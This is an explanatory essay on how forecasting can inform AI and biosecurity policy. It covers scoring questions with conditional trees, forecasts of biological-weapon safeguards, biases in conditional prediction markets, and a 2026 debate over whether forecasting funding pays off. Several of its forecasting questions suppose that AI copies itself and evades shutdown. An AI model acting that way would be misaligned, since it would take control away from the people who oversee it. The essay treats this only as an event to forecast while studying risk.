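One proposed way to find better questions is to build a conditional tree, which starts from a distant outcome and works back to earlier events that would make it more or less likely. The proposal's example of a good first branch is whether AI becomes strong at software engineering by 2030, and its example of a useless one is whether the Red Sox win the World Series.

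### The conditional trees study

The Forecasting Research Institute tried this between May 2022 and October 2023. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg et al., 2024) describes interviews of about an hour each with 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. The interviewer first asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction, defined as a population below 5,000, by 2100. The interviewee then suggested events that were at least 10 per cent likely by some nearer date, often 2030, and would raise that probability a lot. After choosing the best one, the interviewee repeated the exercise for two later dates. Anyone whose idea led to one of the most valuable questions would receive $1,000.

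The researchers turned these ideas into 75 questions. One interviewee had imagined AI denying large numbers of people control over their own lives, for example through a blacklist. The answer to the finished question is yes if AI systems in any country do one of several things by 2030, such as preventing at least 5 per cent of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question. The researchers used these quick answers to choose most of the 13 questions that received a full scoring, at about 20 minutes each. For every question, a superforecaster estimated the chance of a yes and the risk of extinction if the answer was yes. Together with the person's overall estimate of the risk, these imply the risk if the answer is no. Writing U for the disaster and C for a yes,

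score = [P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U|not C), P(U))] ÷ H(P(U))

where D(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) and H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

D measures how far a probability has moved from p to q. H is the highest value the top line could reach, which happens when the answer reveals for certain whether the disaster will happen. The score is therefore the share of a person's uncertainty that the answer should remove, on average. The study calls the top line "value of information", but unlike Howard's measure of the same name, it involves no decision.

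*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. She sees a 35 per cent chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid being shut down. If it does, she would raise her estimate of catastrophe to 28 per cent, and if it doesn't, she would lower it to 15.7 per cent. The Kullback-Leibler divergence (D) between her new and current estimates is 0.0184 in the first case and 0.0062 in the second, which average 0.0104 when weighted by their chances. Dividing that average by the entropy (H) of her current estimate, 0.50, gives the question a score of about 2.1 per cent.

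The superforecasters found the study's questions about 2030 nine times as informative, on average, as popular AI questions about 2030 from forecasting platforms (p = .025). The platform questions were easy to beat because nobody had written them to predict extinction, and two of them, on chess and AI-made films, scored zero. The study's 2030 questions still averaged only 1.2 per cent of the maximum.

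McCaslin and colleagues also surveyed 11 experts who were worried about AI, with four to six of them answering each question.

| Question | Superforecasters | Concerned experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people by 2050 and the response is ineffective | 6.34% | not asked |
| AI shuts many people out of voting, banking, travel or similar by 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
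| Developers shut down a costly AI for seeking power by 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| AI matches human intelligence by 2040 (from a platform) | 0.14% | 4.19% |
| Nobody has built an aligned AGI by 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |

With so few people, one answer can decide a ranking. The question about AI shutting people out scored 25 per cent for one superforecaster, who thought this very unlikely but would have raised their estimate of extinction risk a hundredfold if it happened. Without that person, the question's average score would drop from 3.55 to about 0.5 per cent. Estimates of extinction risk also changed between the main survey in July 2023 and another in early 2024. Two superforecasters roughly quadrupled theirs, and the group's average rose from 0.25 to 0.94 per cent.

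The same answer could also move the two groups' estimates in opposite directions. If nobody had built an aligned AGI by 2070, the experts would raise their estimates by half on average, while the superforecasters would lower theirs by a fifth. The researchers suspect that the superforecasters took the lack of an aligned AGI as a sign that nobody had built AGI at all.

About half of the topic labels on the platforms' questions concerned AI capabilities or investment, and only 7 per cent concerned harms. In the study's set, the shares were 36 and 20 per cent. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that governments that mainly track capabilities and investment may be giving them too much weight. Their results support this only in part, because the experts ranked the platform question about human-level intelligence third of the 13 they saw. A forecast of capability alone can therefore change some people's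 estimates of risk considerably.

### Concerned and sceptical forecasters

In April and May 2023 the institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31. They debated online and in video calls, and by the end each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

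Their forecasts hardly converged. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. The concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent, but three of the six people who lowered their estimates credited governments' response to AI. Researchers in other fields are often this stubborn too. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 per cent of the researchers surveyed reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24 per cent reported no change and 41 per cent said it was complicated.

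The participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, which are events, mostly by 2030, that would change people's estimates of the risk. One of the best at narrowing the disagreement was whether METR or a similar group would find that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. Learning the answer should narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, or by about 5 per cent.

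A single forecasting question is unlikely to change a sceptic's view much, partly because a person's estimate today has to equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later. A sceptic whose estimate is 0.1 per cent can therefore see at most a 1 in 10 chance of it ever rising to 1 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute adds that people who disagree this much are unlikely to find a single question that would bring their estimates close together, because if one existed they would probably disagree less already. Several surprising results together might change their views more, but nobody asked the participants about combinations.

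The two groups gave nearly the same probability that AI would outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100, with medians of 90 per cent among sceptics and 88 per cent among concerned participants. Their estimates of the chance of catastrophe still differed by a factor of more than 100. They disagreed about whether AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond. They also disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median of 2045 among concerned participants and 2450 among sceptics.

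The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared superforecasters with domain experts on 38 questions from a larger tournament in 2022, and found the two groups about equally accurate overall by mid-2025. A government therefore can't yet settle their disagreement by trusting the group with the better record. If it waits for them to agree, it will probably still be waiting after 2030.

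### Informative answers that give little guidance

Each group's most informative question about 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned group would learn most from hearing that well-known alignment researchers had halved their estimates of the risk, and the sceptics from hearing that superforecasters had raised theirs to at least 5 per cent. An official who heard either piece of news would know that something important had happened, but would have to find out what before choosing a policy.

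The question of whether the US government would require testing of AI systems before deployment did worse, scoring zero for the median member of both groups. Those members may still have thought testing useful. Rosenberg and colleagues believe most participants considered what the event would reveal about the world as well as what it would cause. Suppose governments require testing only when AI looks alarming enough to put the risk at 24 per cent, and testing then lowers it to 21 per cent. Someone who also puts the risk at 21 per cent in the calmer world without the rule would give the same answer in both cases, so the question would score zero even though testing works.

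Forecasts about disasters are hard to interpret because an early disaster might be a sign of greater danger but might also frighten governments into acting. In the conditional trees study, the experts would nearly double their estimates of extinction risk if AI shut many people out of voting or banking. When a reader asked about the effect on governments, the Forecasting Research Institute replied that this was mostly why the concerned group in the collaboration would lower its estimates after a series of growing AI disasters. The group's median fell to 17 per cent after such disasters in forecasts that people spent about an hour on, but rose to 37 per cent in ten-minute forecasts on a similar question.

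### Scoring a question by the choice it changes

Even a reliable change in someone's estimate of the risk may not change which policy they choose. One sceptic in the collaboration saw no reason to respond differently to a 1 per cent chance of AI killing most of humanity than to a 25 per cent chance, since both were "too damn high".

Suppose Alice advises a government that can afford either controls inside AI companies or public defences such as DNA screening and offline backups, but not both. She thinks company controls would remove a quarter of the risk and public defences would remove a fifth, whether or not AI can copy itself.

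She could also ask whether anyone will be able to download the strongest models in 2030. She puts the risk at 20 per cent either way, but expects company controls to do little about a model already on thousands of computers.

| What Alice learns | Chance | Risk with neither programme | Company controls remove | Public defences remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 35% | 28% | 7.0 points | 5.6 points |
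| AI can't | 65% | 15.7% | 3.9 points | 3.1 points |
| The strongest models are downloadable | 40% | 20% | 2 points | 7 points |
| They aren't | 60% | 20% | 7 points | 2 points |

On average, company controls remove 5 points and public defences remove 4, so Alice favours company controls if she learns nothing more. Learning whether AI can copy itself would change her estimate of the risk, and the question scores 2.1 per cent on the institute's scale. But company controls would still be better after either answer, so the question doesn't help her make this decision.

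The question of whether the strongest models will be downloadable scores zero on the institute's scale, because either answer would leave her estimate at 20 per cent. But she would switch to public defences if the answer were yes. Knowing the answer would therefore let her remove 7 points of risk either way, 2 more than she could expect to remove without it.

The question about self-copying could change Alice's choice if her alternative were different. If public defences removed 4.5 points whether or not AI could copy itself, she would switch to them on learning that it couldn't, even though the answer would change her beliefs by the same amount as before.

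Estimates of the overall risk are more useful for deciding how much to spend. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.12 per cent, but agrees with Alice about what share of it each programme would remove, would also choose company controls. But by the sceptic's estimate they would remove only 0.03 percentage points, which might not be worth the money. Choosing between programmes requires knowing how they work. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper about AI-risk debates on the Lex Fridman podcast, sorts the two sides' premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. A question about what AI will be able to do in 2030 can settle a factual premise, but the choice of company controls depends on a causal premise about their effect.

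A question's score also depends on which disaster the researchers chose. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* data, a sceptic with the alias Eve put the risk from AI at 3 per cent whether or not, by 2030, AI was involved in at least half of the ten costliest cyberattacks and a breach had killed or injured at least 100 people. The question therefore scored zero for her, but a health minister deciding how much to spend on hospital computers would want to know the answer.

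### Finding such questions more cheaply

Under Karger and colleagues' full plan, forecasters would estimate each policy's effect on every branch of a conditional tree, which would produce a table like Alice's. This would take a lot of work. When McCaslin and colleagues combined just four questions, each superforecaster had to consider 16 possible sets of answers. Estimating the risk for each set under each of two programmes, and under neither, would take 48 estimates.

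An interviewer could shorten the task by starting from the decision. The interviewer would ask an official which options are open and what news would make them switch, instead of asking an expert what would raise the probability of extinction. Forecasters would then need to forecast only those few events. The interview would miss any option the official hadn't thought of, so it would help to have experts propose some too.

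Language models might help write or filter questions, as McCaslin and colleagues suggest. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues examined a similar use in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, where models organised information, structured the debate and proposed experiments in a scientific dispute unrelated to AI risk. A good experiment for two opponents is much like a good forecasting question, because each side should expect a different result. But a model would also need to be told which decision the answer should inform. If it selected only events that would change Alice's estimate of the risk, it would keep the question about self-copying and discard the one about downloadable models.

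## Forecasting what a safeguard would do

Alice already knew how much risk each of her two programmes would remove. Real officials have to find such figures, and one way is to ask experts. In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published what it called the largest study so far of expert views on how AI might help people use biological weapons. In it, 46 experts and 22 superforecasters estimated how much particular AI abilities would raise the risk of an epidemic and how much safeguards would then lower it.

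### The 2025 survey

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that 46 experts gave a median probability of 0.3 per cent to a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. Of these experts, 27 knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and most had a doctorate.

The researchers then described 13 results that tests of AI might produce in early 2026 and asked the forecasters to estimate the risk given each one. The experts' median estimate rose to 1.5 per cent if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Some other abilities raised it by about as much, and the superforecasters gave similar answers.

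Most participants thought AI would not match the top team until after 2030. But the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. AI had probably reached another of the 13 results, a strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

For the questions about safeguards, the experts had to assume that AI had enabled 10 or 50 per cent of non-experts to make live influenza virus.

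| Assumption | Median expert's risk for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the top team of virologists | 1.5% |
| AI lets half of non-experts make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with both kinds of safeguard | 0.4% |

One safeguard requires companies to keep the most advanced AI models proprietary, so that nobody can download them, and to protect them against jailbreaks. The other is a law requiring companies that make DNA to order to screen their customers and orders. Together, the safeguards removed nearly 90 per cent of the increase in risk that the experts attributed to AI. They also brought the risk close to its starting level when AI had helped only 10 per cent of non-experts.

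The experts' mistake about the date does not undermine these estimates, because the question told them what AI could do. A health minister can use the estimates without knowing when AI will reach that point. Since the epidemic would kill at least 100,000 people, a fall in risk from 1.25 to 0.4 per cent would save at least 850 lives a year on average, which the minister can compare with the cost of the safeguards. If AI has only a 1 in 10 chance of giving non-experts this ability by 2028, the figure drops to 85, plus any lives the safeguards would save without that AI ability. The capability forecast then affects how much to spend, but the minister also has an estimate of what the safeguards would achieve.

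### How far to trust the estimates

*We don't know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises the sample. The institute invited about 1,500 experts and only 46 finished, perhaps because it had told them to expect 5 to 15 hours of work. People willing to spend that long on the subject may worry about it more than their colleagues do. That would make all the estimates too high, but it might affect the comparison less. An expert who doubled both 1.25 and 0.4 per cent would still think the safeguards remove about two-thirds of the total risk.

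Experience will not correct the estimates soon either. The chance of a decade without such an epidemic is 88 per cent if the yearly risk is 1.25 per cent, and 96 per cent if it is 0.4 per cent. A government would therefore learn very little from such a decade about which figure was right.

The 0.4 per cent figure is for all the safeguards together, so someone who can adopt only one of them can't tell from it how much that one would help. Together they reduce the risk from 1.25 per cent to 0.4 per cent, which leaves 32 per cent of the original risk. If they work independently, that 32 per cent is the product of the shares that each would leave on its own. Controls on models might leave 40 per cent and DNA screening 80 per cent, or the other way round, so screening alone could reduce the risk to either 1.0 or 0.5 per cent. The controls on models also combine several measures, and a government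 that required protection against jailbreaks but allowed companies to publish their models would probably get less benefit than the full set would give.

Existing policies also differ from the ones the experts considered. DNA screening in the United States was largely voluntary for decades, according to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*. The Biden administration then made some federal funding conditional on buying from companies that screen, and the Trump administration has called for stronger enforcement and wider coverage. A funding condition in one country is much narrower than a legal requirement in every major economy, so 0.4 per cent is not a forecast of what current policy will achieve.

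A later survey casts some doubt on the 1.5 per cent as well. Parry and colleagues questioned their 77 forecasters after August 2025, when o3 had matched the top team. If the earlier experts were right about what that would mean for the risk, the new group should have put the risk for 2028 near 1.5 per cent. Instead, its median estimate for a very similar event was 0.3 per cent, even before anyone knew the novices' results in the laboratory trial.

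The two groups contained different people, and some of the second group may not have heard about o3's score. But the earlier experts may also have read more into the score than it turned out to mean. Most of them expected it after 2030, so imagining it in early 2026 meant imagining that AI had improved much faster than they thought likely, perhaps in many other ways that would help an attacker. Their estimate may have been sensible for that imagined world but a poor guide to how much the score itself changes the risk.

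### When danger leads to the safeguard

The same thing can happen with safeguards, where it can reverse the advice. In an invented example, there are 1,000 equally likely futures. Without a screening law, the yearly risk of an epidemic is 2 per cent in 500 dangerous futures and 0.2 per cent in 500 safer ones. The law halves the risk in every future, but governments pass it mostly when they are alarmed, in 400 of the dangerous futures and 100 of the safer ones.

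| | Danger high | Danger low | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Futures with the law | 400, at 1% | 100, at 0.1% | 0.82% |
| Futures without it | 100, at 2% | 400, at 0.2% | 0.56% |

An excellent forecaster who is asked for the risk if the law exists should say 0.82 per cent, and 0.56 per cent if it doesn't. The law seems to make an epidemic almost one and a half times as likely. But if governments passed it in all 1,000 futures, the average risk would be 0.55 per cent, and if they never passed it, 1.10 per cent. In Pearl's notation,

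P(epidemic | law) = 0.82%, but P(epidemic | do(law)) = 0.55%

The forecaster has made no error. Four in five of the futures with the law are dangerous, compared with one in five of those without it, so the law's existence is evidence of danger. But the law halves the risk within each column.

The 2025 survey made a comparison of this kind, because the experts assumed the same AI ability with and without the safeguards. That removes one important source of confusion, but an expert may still treat the safeguards as evidence about other conditions. If every major economy has passed a screening law, governments may also be inspecting laboratories and sharing intelligence, and the 0.4 per cent estimate would then make the law look more effective than it is. Or they may have passed the law after a narrow escape showed that the danger was greater than anyone had thought, in which case the estimate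 would understate the law's effect. RAND's suggestion of asking how a forecast would change under different policies has the same problem unless forecasters are told why each policy was adopted.

### Betting on decisions

Economists have argued about this problem for years in connection with prediction markets. In 1999 Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, proposed using these markets to advise on decisions. For example, a company's board considering dismissing its chief executive would open two markets in the company's future share price, one for the case where the executive stays and one for the case where the executive goes. The organisers would refund all bets in the market for the case that didn't happen. If traders expect a higher price after a dismissal, the board has a reason to go ahead. Hanson calls the idea futarchy when a government uses it.

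In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025), the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight objects that conditional prediction markets reveal correlations, while a board deciding whether to dismiss its chief executive needs to know about causes. Dynomight imagines that Tesla's chair may have come to hate Elon Musk. Dismissing him would suggest that she does, and that she might damage the company to hurt him. Traders could then expect a low share price after a dismissal even if they thought almost anyone would run Tesla better.

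A prediction market from 2022 shows how hard it can be to tell whether a forecast reflects an action's effects or what the action would reveal about the people taking it. Dynomight reported at the time, in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, that traders put the chance that someone would launch a nuclear weapon in combat that year at 18 per cent if NATO declared a no-fly zone over Ukraine. Related markets implied 5.4 per cent if it didn't. The traders may have feared that NATO and Russian aircraft would clash. But they may also have thought that leaders bold enough to declare the zone would take other risks, such as sending tanks.

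If the chair promised to do whatever the market recommends, the decision would reveal nothing about the chair's private feelings, but the market could still favour the worse option. Dynomight shows this with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Coin B has a 59 per cent chance of being a coin that always lands heads and a 41 per cent chance of being one that always lands tails. Traders buy contracts that pay $1 for heads, and the organisers toss only the coin with the higher price and refund everyone who bet on the other. Coin B is the better bet even though coin A is more likely to land heads, because if somebody discovers that coin B always lands tails, its price will collapse and the people who bet on it will get their money back.

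Bolton Bailey tried the game on Manifold, a prediction site, and describes the dispute in *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*. Traders priced coin B well above coin A, as Dynomight had predicted, until Bailey revealed the truth about coin B a day before the market closed.

### Hanson's replies

Hanson had raised the problem long before his critics did. He listed "decision selection bias" among the possible difficulties in a 2002 talk, and in *Conditional Markets* he used the example of whether moving American troops would make a war more likely. In his view, the bias arises only when traders set a price, new information then comes out, and somebody uses it to make the decision. In Bailey's game the prices were right by the time the market closed, because everyone knew the truth about coin B.

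Dynomight therefore changed the rules so that each day there is a small chance that the market closes and an equal chance that the organisers reveal whether coin B always lands heads. A contract on coin B now stands with probability 0.795, because half the time the market closes first, and the other half the contract stands only if the coin always lands heads. It pays out with probability 0.59, so a fair price is 0.59 ÷ 0.795, or about 74 cents. If the market closes at that price, the organisers will toss coin B, even though it is the worse coin.

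In his reply, *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that prices in both games are badly biased and that following them would be a mistake. He advises avoiding games with that structure. If nobody knows when the decision will come, the organisers should open a market just before each possible moment, with three options: toss coin A, toss coin B or wait. No news can then arrive between the price and the decision, and coin B should trade at 59 cents.

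The two men agree about the coins, then, and disagree about how often real decisions can meet Hanson's conditions. <br>

In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson recommends letting people with the decision-makers' information trade in the market, and announcing exactly when the decision will be made. He also thinks the bias seldom changes which option looks best. A legislature voting on a public bill on a fixed day comes fairly close to his conditions. A government that relies on secret intelligence, or an AI company with unpublished test results, comes close only if its staff is allowed to trade or the information becomes public first.

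Dynomight also offers a proof that no change to the payouts can fix the problem as long as bets are refunded when the market price is below some threshold. Suppose two traders agree about what a safeguard would do if the market approved it, but disagree about what it would do if the market rejected it. They should offer the same price, because neither can win or lose money on the case where they disagree.

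One reader of Dynomight's post replied that this matters less for picking the best option. Traders can safely overpay for an option only while it looks likely to lose, because they get a refund only if it loses. If that is right, a funder might use a market to choose well between two safeguards and still get a wrong estimate of how much the rejected one would have achieved. A funder deciding whether either safeguard is worth its price would still need a better estimate.

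### Leaving some decisions to chance

The most dependable remedy is to make some decisions at random. In Dynomight's version, the decision-maker rolls a 20-sided die. If it lands on 20, a coin toss makes the decision and the bets stand. Otherwise, everyone gets a refund and the decision-maker chooses freely, with the market prices as advice. Because bets pay out only when the coin decides, traders have to predict what each option would do if it were chosen regardless of the situation. The coin will agree with the decision-maker half the time, so about 1 decision in 40 goes against their judgement.

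A gentler version always goes ahead with an option the market favours and tries a disfavoured one a tenth of the time, with bets ten times as large. The larger bets balance the frequent refunds, so traders again gain by stating what they believe. *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* suggests opening 1,000 markets on different questions and counting only one, chosen at random.

Hanson would randomly reject about 5 per cent of the proposals that a market had approved, because failing to make a good change usually does less harm than making a bad one. These random rejections should give sound estimates of what happens without a proposal, but estimates of what happens with it could still be biased.

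Some decisions are too important to make at random. Dynomight hopes that NATO would not toss a coin over a no-fly zone, and the same applies to a national screening law. Hanson has suggested betting on elections, with the bets standing only if the vote is nearly tied, because chance largely decides such votes. The same could be done for a vote on a screening bill, although officials may half-heartedly enforce a law that barely passes.

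Fixing the dates helps less. If the law must pass by June and the bet covers epidemics in the following two years, those epidemics can't be the reason for the law, but the alarm that led to it can still be a sign of danger. Dynomight concludes that people should use conditional markets more, but treat their prices as cautiously as they would any observational statistics.

### Estimating the effect step by step

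Forecasters can also work out which step towards the harm a safeguard would block. Righetti's 2025 GovAI report, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, provides a model for this. The model covers attacks by individuals or very small groups, and combines six quantities: how many people have a given level of training, what share could make a known virus, what share could overcome the practical obstacles, what share would try in a given year, how likely a release is to become an epidemic, and how many people it would kill.

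Righetti imagines AI that lets another 10 per cent of science graduates make a virus such as influenza and also helps with planning. In this scenario, the yearly risk of an epidemic rises from 0.15 per cent to about 1 per cent, which adds 12,000 expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion in damage. He leaves new safeguards out of the calculation so that decision-makers can use the result to judge what safeguards are worth. If DNA screening stopped half of the people who would otherwise overcome the practical obstacles, whatever their training, the risk would halve.

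The model also shows assumptions that a single estimate would leave out. For example, Righetti expects people without specialist training would be twice as likely to try if they knew AI made success more likely. Without that assumption, multiplying his central figures gives a risk of roughly 0.7 per cent instead of 1.1 per cent. A safeguard with a reputation for working might therefore deter some attempts as well as defeat others, and a test of whether it blocks dangerous requests would not measure the deterrent effect.

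Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own figures. Their medians were mostly close to Righetti's, but they had read his draft first, which may have drawn them towards his numbers. Their uncertainty grew with each step. The range spanned a factor of about ten for the number of capable people, 100 for the risk of an epidemic, and 1,000 for deaths. The early steps are also the easiest for researchers to test.

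### Scoring forecasts of a safeguard

Nobody can score a forecast of a safeguard's effect on epidemics, because we will never see 2028 both with and without it. But researchers can randomly assign a safeguard in a trial, and forecasters can predict the difference between the groups. Researchers could repeat the novice trial, giving some participants models with biological filters and others models without them, and learn within months who best predicted the filters' effect. For DNA screening, a regulator could introduce a new checking procedure at randomly chosen companies, send both these and the other companies harmless test orders that should arouse suspicion, and count how many each group fills.

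The organisers would need to choose the measure for scoring the forecasts before seeing the result. In the original trial, the superforecasters came closer on the change in percentage points and the virologists came closer on the ratio between the two completion rates, so an organiser who chose the measure afterwards could call either group more accurate.

One trial is also a noisy test of forecasters, especially a trial in which so few people succeeded. Parry and colleagues scored their forecasters on 12 questions about it. The top 15 were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, with no virologists. After learning the result, this group put the risk of a major outbreak in 2028 at 0.10 per cent, half the figure for everyone who answered again. Their record is a reason to listen to them about laboratory work, but it is weaker evidence of how well they would judge terrorists' intentions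 or the spread of a disease, which the trial did not test.

Trials are expensive, but forecasters don't need one for every safeguard. Dynomight suggests collecting proposals for 100 trials, opening a market on the result of each, and funding five at random. Traders can't know which five will be funded, so they have reason to think carefully about all 100. The funder pays the traders who predicted the five results correctly, refunds trades in the other 95 markets, and uses the forecasts from those markets to choose ten more trials. A government that did this for 100 safeguards would get at least a rough estimate for each and a way to check how good the estimates are.

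A trial of a filter or a screening rule measures the share of attempts it stops, which is often enough to choose between two safeguards against the same threat. To estimate how many lives either would save, a government also needs the number of attempts, which it still has to estimate from judgements like those in the 2025 survey. The share a safeguard stops may also change, because attackers look for ways around it once it is in use. In 2028, for example, anyone using a forecast based on Anthropic's 2025 jailbreak tests would first need to check it against newer attacks.

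## The 2026 dispute over whether anyone acts on forecasts

A government could pay for forecasts of 100 safeguards and then choose among the safeguards for other reasons. In 2026 a former top-ranked user of the prediction site Manifold argued that forecasts have done little to improve decisions. *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* estimates that effective altruist donors have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting, and finds no proof that anyone made better decisions as a result.

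The author compares this with other causes the same donors support. The Against Malaria Foundation has saved about 200,000 lives by the author's count, and campaigners have got hundreds of millions of hens out of cages. It made sense to try a few risky grants in case forecasting proved a great success, but funders who give for that reason have to stop if it doesn't. The author suspects that donors continue because forecasting is fun and has become part of their culture. People who move a market from 57 to 53 per cent can mistake what is mostly a game for an improvement in the world's knowledge.

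The $100 million is a rough figure. The Swift Centre, a British forecasting consultancy, denied receiving the millions the post attributed to it, and the author promised a correction. Another commenter guessed that donors concerned with AI and the long-term future spend perhaps $10 million a year on forecasting, and only if METR and *AI 2027* are counted. Whether they are counted matters because METR's measurements have had visible uses. For example, METR's own staff learned from them that they needed harder tests. The author mainly criticizes a narrower kind of forecasting, the tournaments and markets in which many people give probabilities for well-defined questions.

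### The Forecasting Research Institute's reply

Josh Rosenberg, who co-founded the Forecasting Research Institute with Tetlock and is its chief executive, opened his reply by stating that interest. He conceded that forecasting's impact has been "far from the dream I've long had for it" and that researchers still struggle to fit forecasts about policies to what decision-makers need. He is disappointed that experts and superforecasters so often underestimate AI's progress on benchmarks, and he is unsure whether the research will be useful enough.

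But he thinks it has already affected important decisions. He also points out that the institute is only a little over three years old and that most attempts to serve decision-makers directly are about as new.

| Effect that Rosenberg describes | What outsiders can see | What they can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Informed AI companies' policies on dangerous capabilities | The institute's published studies of biological risk | Which policies changed, and in which direction |
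| Advised senior American national security officials | Only his account | What the officials decided |
| Informed grants by Coefficient Giving | That he says it commissioned research | Which grants changed |
| Reached readers through newspapers and major AI reports | The citations | Whether any reader acted differently |
| Helped prompt a call for better AI benchmarks | The funder's text and the grants that followed | Whether the call would have happened anyway |

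Rosenberg says the institute has shown its funders additional evidence that it can't publish because of confidentiality. The funders may have good reasons to keep funding it, but other donors have to trust their judgement. The critic offered to sign a non-disclosure agreement. A researcher at the Social Science Prediction Platform, which collects forecasts of research results, suggested that forecasters pool their private cases and estimate the effects. An outside reviewer would need to see the projects that changed nothing as well as the successes.

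The missing details also matter because a forecast can make a decision worse. One commenter feared that superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk had led AI companies to adopt weaker policies. Rosenberg answered that the institute's work in this area has mostly concerned biological and cyber risks and the safeguards against them, where superforecasters and specialists tend to agree. Both groups could still be wrong, and outsiders can't tell whether the advice made any company more cautious.

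### The call for better benchmarks

Rosenberg's easiest example to check involves the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran with 169 people between June and October 2022. He says it showed that most AI benchmarks would soon be saturated, meaning models would score too high to be distinguished. He says it also showed that progress on these benchmarks did not explain why people disagreed about AI's impact. According to Rosenberg, the institute heard that these findings influenced a funder's decision to pay for better benchmarks.

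The funder, Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy), issued the call in November 2023. It wanted tests of how well AI agents could do consequential work in the real world. Some experts expected agents to outperform professionals at virtually all tasks within five to twenty years, while others expected a modest effect on a few sectors. Existing benchmarks could not settle the argument because most only tested chatbots on self-contained questions.

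The footnotes cite the tournament as evidence for this. Open Philanthropy reports that the most concerned third of participants gave a median extinction risk from AI of 7.5 per cent by 2100, and the least concerned third gave 0.01 per cent. Yet both groups expected the best models to score about 87 per cent on MATH, a test of competition mathematics, and 89 per cent on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, by 2030. Since both groups expected these scores, models reaching them would not show which group is right about the risk.

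Another footnote cites early results from the institute's collaboration between concerned and sceptical forecasters. On the question about self-copying AI, the concerned group's median was 28.3 per cent and the sceptics' was 1 per cent. The funder took this as preliminary evidence that harder, more realistic tests could change people's minds. It also thanked Ezra Karger, a co-author of the collaboration's report, for comments on a draft.

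The text therefore supports Rosenberg's account of what the tournament contributed to the argument, but it doesn't say that the tournament prompted the call. It uses the forecast scores to show that the two sides agreed, not to warn that the tests would soon be too easy. The agreement would have supported the same point even if both groups had been badly wrong about the date.

Other evidence of the funder's reasons comes from Ajeya Cotra, who drafted most of the call. Before launching it, Cotra wrote to 47 senior people in AI safety that better measurements could convince others that advanced AI was near, if that was true, and make it possible to tie precautions to what models could do. An early description of the project did raise concerns about how quickly models were mastering benchmarks, but the evidence it cited was Steinhardt's tournament, whose forecasters had underestimated that pace.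 It mentioned the institute's tournament only as an example of forecasting work that Cotra wanted to support.

The institute's findings may still have influenced unrecorded discussions. In September 2023, two months before the call, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) reported a separate $75,000 prize for the tournament's report. Schukraft called its results "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview" and disclosed $6.3 million in grants for the institute's later research. The funder clearly took this challenge seriously, but the announcement names no grant that the funder changed because of it.

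The critic suggested valuing such cases by estimating how much the changed decision was worth and how much the forecasters raised its probability. By July 2024 the call had led to $25 million in grants. If each dollar did 20 per cent more good than it would have done elsewhere, the call was worth an extra $5 million. The tournament's share of that would be $500,000 if it raised the chance of the call from 70 to 80 per cent, or the full $5 million if the call would never have happened without it. The estimate varies tenfold because nobody recorded beforehand how likely the call was.

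The grants did produce tests that people used. In 2025, Coefficient Giving's *Capability evaluations are not on track* reported that the British and American AI safety institutes had used two of the benchmarks, LAB-Bench for biology and Cybench for hacking, to test models before release. One of those models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, already matched or beat humans in two of LAB-Bench's five categories. The funder put out a new call for harder tests, partly because models were mastering some of the existing ones.

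The institute benefited from the first call too. Open Philanthropy gave it $100,000 to work with Steinhardt's lab on a benchmark of how well language models forecast. The grant gives the institute another reason to think well of the call, but it is irrelevant to what caused the call.

### Why organisations stop using forecasts

Michael Story, who worked on the tournaments that identified the first superforecasters and later joined the Swift Centre, usually advises organisations not to run their own. In *Why I generally don't recommend internal prediction markets or forecasting tournaments*, he mentions research attributing the limited use of these methods to bureaucratic politics, leaders' lack of interest in probabilities, and ignorance of how accurate the methods are. He thinks this explanation is too convenient for forecasters, because he gives the same advice to leaders who are eager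 to try.

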